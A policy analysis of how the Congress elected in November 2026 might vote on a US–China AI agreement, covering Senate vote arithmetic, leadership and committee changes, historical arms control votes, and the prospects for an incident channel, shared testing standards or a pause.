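From January 2027, a treaty would need the votes of 11 Republican senators instead of 20, provided every senator on the Democratic side supported it. Democrats gained nine Senate seats in the elections of 3 November 2026, giving them 54. With the two independents who sit with them, Sanders and Angus King, they will have 56 votes to the Republicans' 44. In the House, *U.S. Midterm Elections Augur Oversight Shift* (Liang, 2026) counted at least 259 Democrats. By 5 December, Democrats had won at least 260 seats and Republicans at least 173, with two undecided.

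*The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites exit polls in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Voters could give that answer because they were angry about electricity bills or because they feared superintelligence, so the polls are poor evidence of what voters want from China.

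### The new arithmetic

If all senators vote, a treaty needs 67 votes, and Republicans must supply any that the Democratic side does not. A bill approving an agreement needs 60 votes to end a filibuster, so with the same Democratic-side support it requires seven fewer Republicans.

| Vote | Republicans needed if all 56 agree | Republicans needed if ten of the 56 defect |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty, Senate (67) | 11 of 44 | 21 of 44 |
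| Bill, Senate cloture (60) | 4 of 44 | 14 of 44 |
| Bill, House (218) | None, with at least 42 votes to spare | None, with at least 32 to spare if ten House Democrats defect too |

Sponsors could find four Republican senators with their own reasons to care about the subject, but they could hardly find 21, nearly half the Republican conference, without help from Republican leaders.

Ten defections is a realistic number to test, because eight of the nine seats Democrats gained are in states that Trump won in 2024. But Democratic senators from Kansas or Texas would risk little with their voters by supporting an agreement Trump had signed. The defectors might well be senators from safer states who thought the agreement too weak or did not believe China would keep it.

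The Senate can add a reservation to a treaty by simple majority, though abiding by one is harder. If 44 Republicans supported a reservation, they would need seven Democrats to add it, and a demand about religious prisoners or intrusive inspections could attract that many.

### Schumer's victory over Van Hollen

Chris Van Hollen, who had led the September letter asking Trump for a formal AI agreement with China, challenged Schumer for the party leadership soon after the election. Schumer won by 38 votes to 12 on 1 December (Kight, 2026, *Schumer reelected as Senate Dem leader*). It was the first contest for the job since 1994.

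AI was part of Van Hollen's campaign. Giella reported in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (2026) that he published a plan on 23 November that included mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, liability for developers and stronger export controls. But his defeat is weak evidence that Democrats dislike his views on AI, because the ballot was secret and the argument was mostly about whether the party needed a new leader after Schumer's decade in charge. MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026) noted that the two men agree on most issues and that some senators were bargaining over committee seats and leadership posts before the vote. Van Hollen's six public supporters were Sanders, Merkley, Slotkin and three newly elected senators.

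The result matters more for the filibuster. Stanton (2026) reports in *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team* that Van Hollen wanted to change how it works. If the Senate let a simple majority end debate on bills, Democrats could approve an agreement by statute without any Republican votes, and if ten Democrats defected, they would need five Republicans instead of 14. Van Hollen may have wanted a smaller change, and Schumer's win makes a large one less likely. Changing the filibuster would not lower the two-thirds vote that the Constitution requires for a treaty.

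Schumer then gave posts to several senators who want strict AI rules. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress* (2026) lists Warren as chair of the steering committee, Warner as vice chair of the conference, Sanders as chair of outreach, and Schiff and Luján in junior posts. Schatz, who cosponsored Warner's safety bill, will be the whip, who counts and rounds up votes. Schumer himself will control the Senate's schedule. His record suggests that he firmly supports chip controls and has a general interest in AI safety, but he has not said what kind of agreement he would bring to a vote.

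### New chairs and missing allies

A treaty would go first to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which Chris Coons is due to chair. He favours dialogue with China, but he and Ricketts also led the May resolution on the threat China poses, so he would probably want strong terms before advancing a treaty. The committee's Republicans could include several chip hawks. Its *Committee Membership* lists Risch, Ricketts and McCormick as current members, and all three will still be in the Senate.

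Jack Reed will chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Adam Smith of Washington will chair the House Armed Services Committee. They will have a large say over what goes into the NDAA, the easiest bill for approving a modest agreement. In 2024 Reed and King helped propose licences for the largest models. Liang expects King to lead the subcommittee on nuclear forces. King supports the programme to modernise American nuclear weapons, including a new nuclear cruise missile for ships and submarines, so Republicans would find it hard to dismiss him as soft on defence.

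A bill on AI developers would probably still go through Senate Commerce. Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate*, a law firm's guide to the new Congress, explains that the majority party chooses chairs mainly by seniority. That would give the committee to Maria Cantwell, who signed Van Hollen's letter. Cruz would lose his power to block bills such as Hawley's in committee, though he could still filibuster them. Warren is the senior Democrat on Banking, which handles export controls, and CBS News' *These Massachusetts Democrats are set to chair powerful congressional committees in 2027* lists her.

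The biggest change is in the House, where Hakeem Jeffries is set to replace Johnson as Speaker and Gregory Meeks, who led the House Democrats' letter on AI diplomacy with China, will chair Foreign Affairs. A bill approving an agreement could then reach the House floor without Republican permission.

Senate Republicans look less promising than the totals suggest, because some likely supporters of an agreement are leaving. Steve Daines, who wanted steady contact with Beijing, is retiring. So is Thom Tillis, who publicly disagreed with Trump about the danger of AI. Susan Collins of Maine, who lost her seat, was one of the 13 Republicans who voted in 2010 for New START, the nuclear treaty with Russia. Of those 13, only Lisa Murkowski of Alaska will still be in the Senate. Democrats also lose Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire, whom Liang describes as a key Senate advocate for that treaty.

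### Proposals for an AI committee

Before the leadership vote, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked both candidates for a "day-one plan" on AI. In a letter dated 19 November, he proposed a Senate select committee on AI (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He also wanted senators to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own capabilities without human direction. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were already debating how to set up guardrails quickly.

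Ruben Gallego had proposed a bipartisan select committee in September, before the election, and so had Luján. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reports that he wanted one panel to coordinate AI policy. Van Hollen answered Hickenlooper by proposing a joint committee of both chambers instead. Slotkin also wants a joint committee, and Popli reported that Slotkin's model is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946.

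The type of committee would affect an agreement with China. Hickenlooper's committee would "complement" the existing ones, which suggests that it would hold hearings and leave legislation to Commerce and the others. The atomic energy committee had much more power. It could send bills to the floor of both chambers, and a 1954 law required presidents to submit agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation to it and wait 30 days before the agreements took effect. An AI committee with the same powers could see an agreement's terms early and draft the bill approving it, though a treaty would still go to Coons. The committee would also give opponents one more place to block a deal, and the existing chairs would be reluctant to give up their authority.

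*A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, supports a joint committee because of the danger from AI that automates its own development. Hickok and Rotenberg are more concerned with how any new body would work. They criticise Schumer for conducting much of the Senate's AI work in 2023 behind closed doors, and want public hearings this time. Closed sessions are useful in arms control because senators cannot judge whether an agreement can be verified without hearing what American intelligence can detect. But a committee that did most of its work in private would give the public little reason to trust an agreement that both governments had reasons to oversell.

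### What a Republican president's support is worth

Congress can approve an agreement only if the president has made one. Trump's term runs until January 2029, so any new AI agreement before the 120th Congress would almost certainly have a Republican president's signature.

*The Ratification Premium* (2018), by Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz, argues that dovish presidents have to make more concessions than hawkish ones to get arms control agreements through the Senate. Doves in the Senate usually want the agreement anyway. Hawks are harder to persuade, and they can demand concessions from a dovish president in return for their support, often more military spending. A hawkish president has less need to prove that the deal is safe.

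The Senate's record fits this fairly well. Reagan's missile treaty passed easily, as did the first START treaty under George H. W. Bush, by 93 to 6, and George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia, by 95 to 0. Barack Obama got New START through by 71 to 26, after promising about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American nuclear weapons. Bill Clinton lost the 1999 vote on a nuclear test ban. One exception is the second START treaty, which passed by 87 to 4 under Clinton, though George H. W. Bush had signed it. Another is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 26 Republicans voted against even though he had signed it too.

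The three votes below took place under Democratic presidents, so they probably understate the Republican support Trump could get. The last columns show the result if each treaty won the same share of the 44 Republicans in the next Senate.

| Treaty | Republicans in favour | Same share of 44 | Total with all 56 Democrats and independents | Total after ten defections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | 29 of 55 | 23 | 79 | 69 |
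| Nuclear test ban, 1999 | 4 of 54 | 3 | 59 | 49 |
| New START, 2010 | 13 of 42 | 14 | 70 | 60 |

If Republicans supported an AI treaty at the same rate as they supported New START, a united Democratic caucus could pass it with three votes to spare. If ten Democrats defected, the same Republican support would be just enough to pass a bill but seven votes short for a treaty. If Republicans supported a bill only at the rate they supported the test ban treaty, it would fall one vote short even with every Democrat in favour. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because a treaty's content affects the vote as much as the president's party does.

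The research applies best to deregulatory Republicans, most of whom waited for Trump in September. If he told them that limiting both the United States and China protected the American lead, many would probably believe him.

It carries over less well to China hawks, because they don't see Trump as a fellow hawk on chips. Cotton, Banks and Ricketts have spent two years trying to write into law controls that he might otherwise relax. They could demand export controls from Trump in return for their votes, much as hawks demanded nuclear spending from Obama. If the chip measures pass in the defence bill this winter, the hawks will already have part of what they want, and some of them could be easier to persuade.

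The other difficulty is that the theory relies on doves supporting a hawk's agreement, as Democrats did under Reagan. Democrats on the Foreign Relations Committee gave Trump no credit for starting AI talks in May, and they will spend the next two years investigating his administration. Still, 17 Democratic senators asked him in September to negotiate, and they would find it awkward to vote against what they had requested. AI limits also differ from past arms control, which restricted weapons that governments owned. Limits on frontier models would cost some of the richest companies in the country money, and those companies can lobby senators of both parties.

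### Human control of nuclear weapons and an incident channel

If Trump and Xi turned the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons and the September incident channel into a binding agreement, it would very likely get 67 votes in the Senate, even if ten Democrats voted against it.

Progressive tech critics, such as Markey, Warren and Sanders, and safety-minded members, such as Lieu and Beyer, backed the stricter nuclear bill of 2023, which is good evidence of their support. The evidence of Republican support is moderate, because it comes from the 2024 policy statement and the Trump administration's proposal to share incident reports.

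Deregulatory Republicans would have little to object to, since the agreement would impose no obligations on American companies unless it required them to report incidents to the government.

Hawks such as Cotton and Banks, and the populist Hawley, have taken no clear position on the channel. Some hawks might fear that reporting a failure would reveal a weakness in American systems to Beijing. They could ask for a military-secrets exemption, which China would want too. A condition that China disclose the size of its nuclear arsenal would be a more serious threat to the channel, because many senators would find it reasonable and Beijing would almost certainly refuse.

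However, the president may never ask for a vote. The United States and the Soviet Union used executive agreements to set up their hotline in 1963 and to commit in 1971 to notifying each other of nuclear accidents. An AI incident channel closely resembles both. If Trump and Xi follow that precedent, support in Congress will matter mainly because it makes the agreement harder for a later Congress to undo.

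### Shared testing standards, with chip controls kept

In the second case, the United States and China would test frontier models against the same standards, and each would let the other check that the tests took place. The United States would keep its chip controls. China might not sign such an agreement, but if it did, the Senate could well approve it.

| Faction | Likely position | Evidence | Strength |
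|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-minded members | Van Hollen and Cantwell for, Warner, Schatz and Blumenthal probably for | September letter for the first two, domestic safety bills for the others | Good for the signers, moderate for the rest |
| Progressive tech critics | Warren for, Sanders probably for although he wants more | September letter, and his call for a treaty | Good for Warren, moderate for Sanders |
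| China hawks | Kim and Schumer probably for, Cotton, Banks and Ricketts undecided | Sponsorship of chip controls | Weak |
| Populist conservatives | Hawley undecided | Bills for testing at home and for separation from China | Weak, because they point in opposite directions |
| Deregulatory Republicans | Cruz probably against, Thune undecided | Cruz's 2024 letter on foreign rules, Thune's draft with Klobuchar | Moderate for Cruz, weak for Thune |

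Keeping the chip controls makes this coalition possible. Warren, Kim and Schumer could support the agreement without seeming to help Nvidia, and Republican hawks would lose their best reason to oppose it.

If Democrats were united, sponsors of a bill would need four Republicans, and six are plausible candidates. Jerry Moran of Kansas has perhaps the most relevant record, because he backed licences for the largest models in 2024. Kennedy introduced his own kill switch bill while Trump was calling the danger a hoax. Rounds and Young helped to write the 2024 roadmap, which raised the possibility of testing before release. Hawley wants compulsory testing, and Thune has been negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models. All six records concern American developers, and none shows how the senator would vote once Chinese officials were involved.

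Even if all six Republicans agreed, a treaty would need at least five more. Those five would be senators with no strong record on AI safety, voting largely because Trump had asked them to. If ten Democrats defected, the treaty would need 15 Republicans beyond the six, and Trump and Thune would have to campaign for it.

The fight over state laws could complicate the bill, because Republicans might offer their votes in return for preemption, which Cruz has sought since 2025. The bill would end up with fewer votes if, for example, that trade won five Republicans and lost six Democrats. Sponsors could avoid the problem by limiting the bill to what the agreement required and leaving preemption to domestic legislation, but Republicans might refuse to support it because they would lose a chance to use their bargaining power.

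To verify an agreement, a hawk like Ricketts would want American experts to see how Chinese companies test their models. China would then ask to see how OpenAI or Anthropic tests its own, and those companies would worry about losing trade secrets. Senators who agree to inspections in principle could still disagree about which inspectors to allow into American companies. A reasonable compromise might limit inspectors to test results and records, but hawks would then ask how inspectors could know that a company had tested its best model.

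If Trump negotiated this agreement, Democrats could probably pass it by statute and would have a fair chance of approving it as a treaty. The main uncertainty is whether he would negotiate it.

### A mutual pause or a ban on superintelligence

The third case has far fewer declared supporters. Sanders, Warren and Slotkin have each called for a pause. Warren also signed Van Hollen's letter, but its other 16 signers asked Trump only to consider a pause. Counting all 17 signers as supporters, along with Sanders and Slotkin, gives at most 19 senators, before subtracting signers who leave in January. A treaty would need 48 more votes, so the support of all 44 Republicans would not be enough.

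The outcome therefore depends first on uncommitted Democrats such as Hickenlooper. According to *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026), he wants to race China while regulating frontier models like nuclear weapons and aircraft. He has also questioned whether AI needs "unlimited" self-improvement. He might vote against a pause on all advanced development but for a ban on recursive self-improvement that applied to both the US and China. Such a ban would leave ordinary products alone, so it could also appeal to safety-minded Democrats like Warner and Schatz. However, it would be very hard to verify, since the work could take place inside a company's own data centre with nothing released.

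No Republican senator has publicly supported either measure. Cruz would almost certainly oppose both, and Thune probably would too. Republican hawks want to increase the American lead, and a pause would at best keep it the same. Hawley is the populist most worth persuading because he fears losing control of AI, but he also wants to separate American AI from China's, so there is little reason to expect his support.

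If all 56 senators on the Democratic side voted for the treaty, it would need 11 Republicans, and if ten of the 56 defected, it would need 21. Either number seems likely only if Trump changes his mind or an accident is serious enough to frighten both parties. Trump turned towards the White House accord in September, which suggests that he can change his mind, though the accord did not require anyone to slow down.

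In practice, sponsors would do no better with a statute. They would need only four Republicans if Democrats were united, but Democrats are less likely to unite on this than on either of the other agreements. New senators such as Adam Hamilton of Kansas and James Talarico of Texas, whom MPR News counts as moderates, would have to explain to voters in their states why they had voted to stop an industry that Republicans describe as vital to beating China.

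### How Congress could undo an executive agreement

If Trump made an AI agreement without Congress, opponents there would have to act afterward. A vote of both chambers would not be enough to cancel it, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress must send such decisions to the president, who can veto them. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 House members if everyone voted, so opponents could need as many senators to cancel an executive agreement as supporters would need to approve a treaty.

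Which coalition could reach two thirds depends on the agreement. If Trump traded advanced chips for vague promises on safety, all 56 senators on the Democratic side might oppose him, and they would need 11 Republican hawks to reach two thirds. In the House, Democrats would need about 30 Republicans, which is conceivable given the lopsided committee vote for the AI OVERWATCH Act. If Trump agreed to shared testing and kept the chip controls, the opposition would be mainly Republican. Even if all 44 Republican senators voted together, they would need 23 Democrats, and they would be unlikely to find that many.

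The Iran nuclear deal shows that an agreement can survive majority opposition in Congress. In September 2015, 58 senators voted to end debate on a resolution against it, two short of the 60 they needed, so Obama never had to use his veto. Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018, which did not require congressional approval.

Besides attaching a spending ban to the NDAA, opponents could refuse to provide new money. A Democratic House could do that without passing anything, since no agency can spend money Congress has not provided. This would hurt an inspection programme because it needs staff and equipment for years. It would have little effect on an incident channel, which the two governments can keep running with the money they already have.

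Opponents might not need to do anything to stop a pause. Trump could promise Xi that American companies would stop training larger models, but he would need legal authority to make them stop. If existing law did not give him enough, a company could challenge his order in court, and 41 senators could block a bill granting him the authority.
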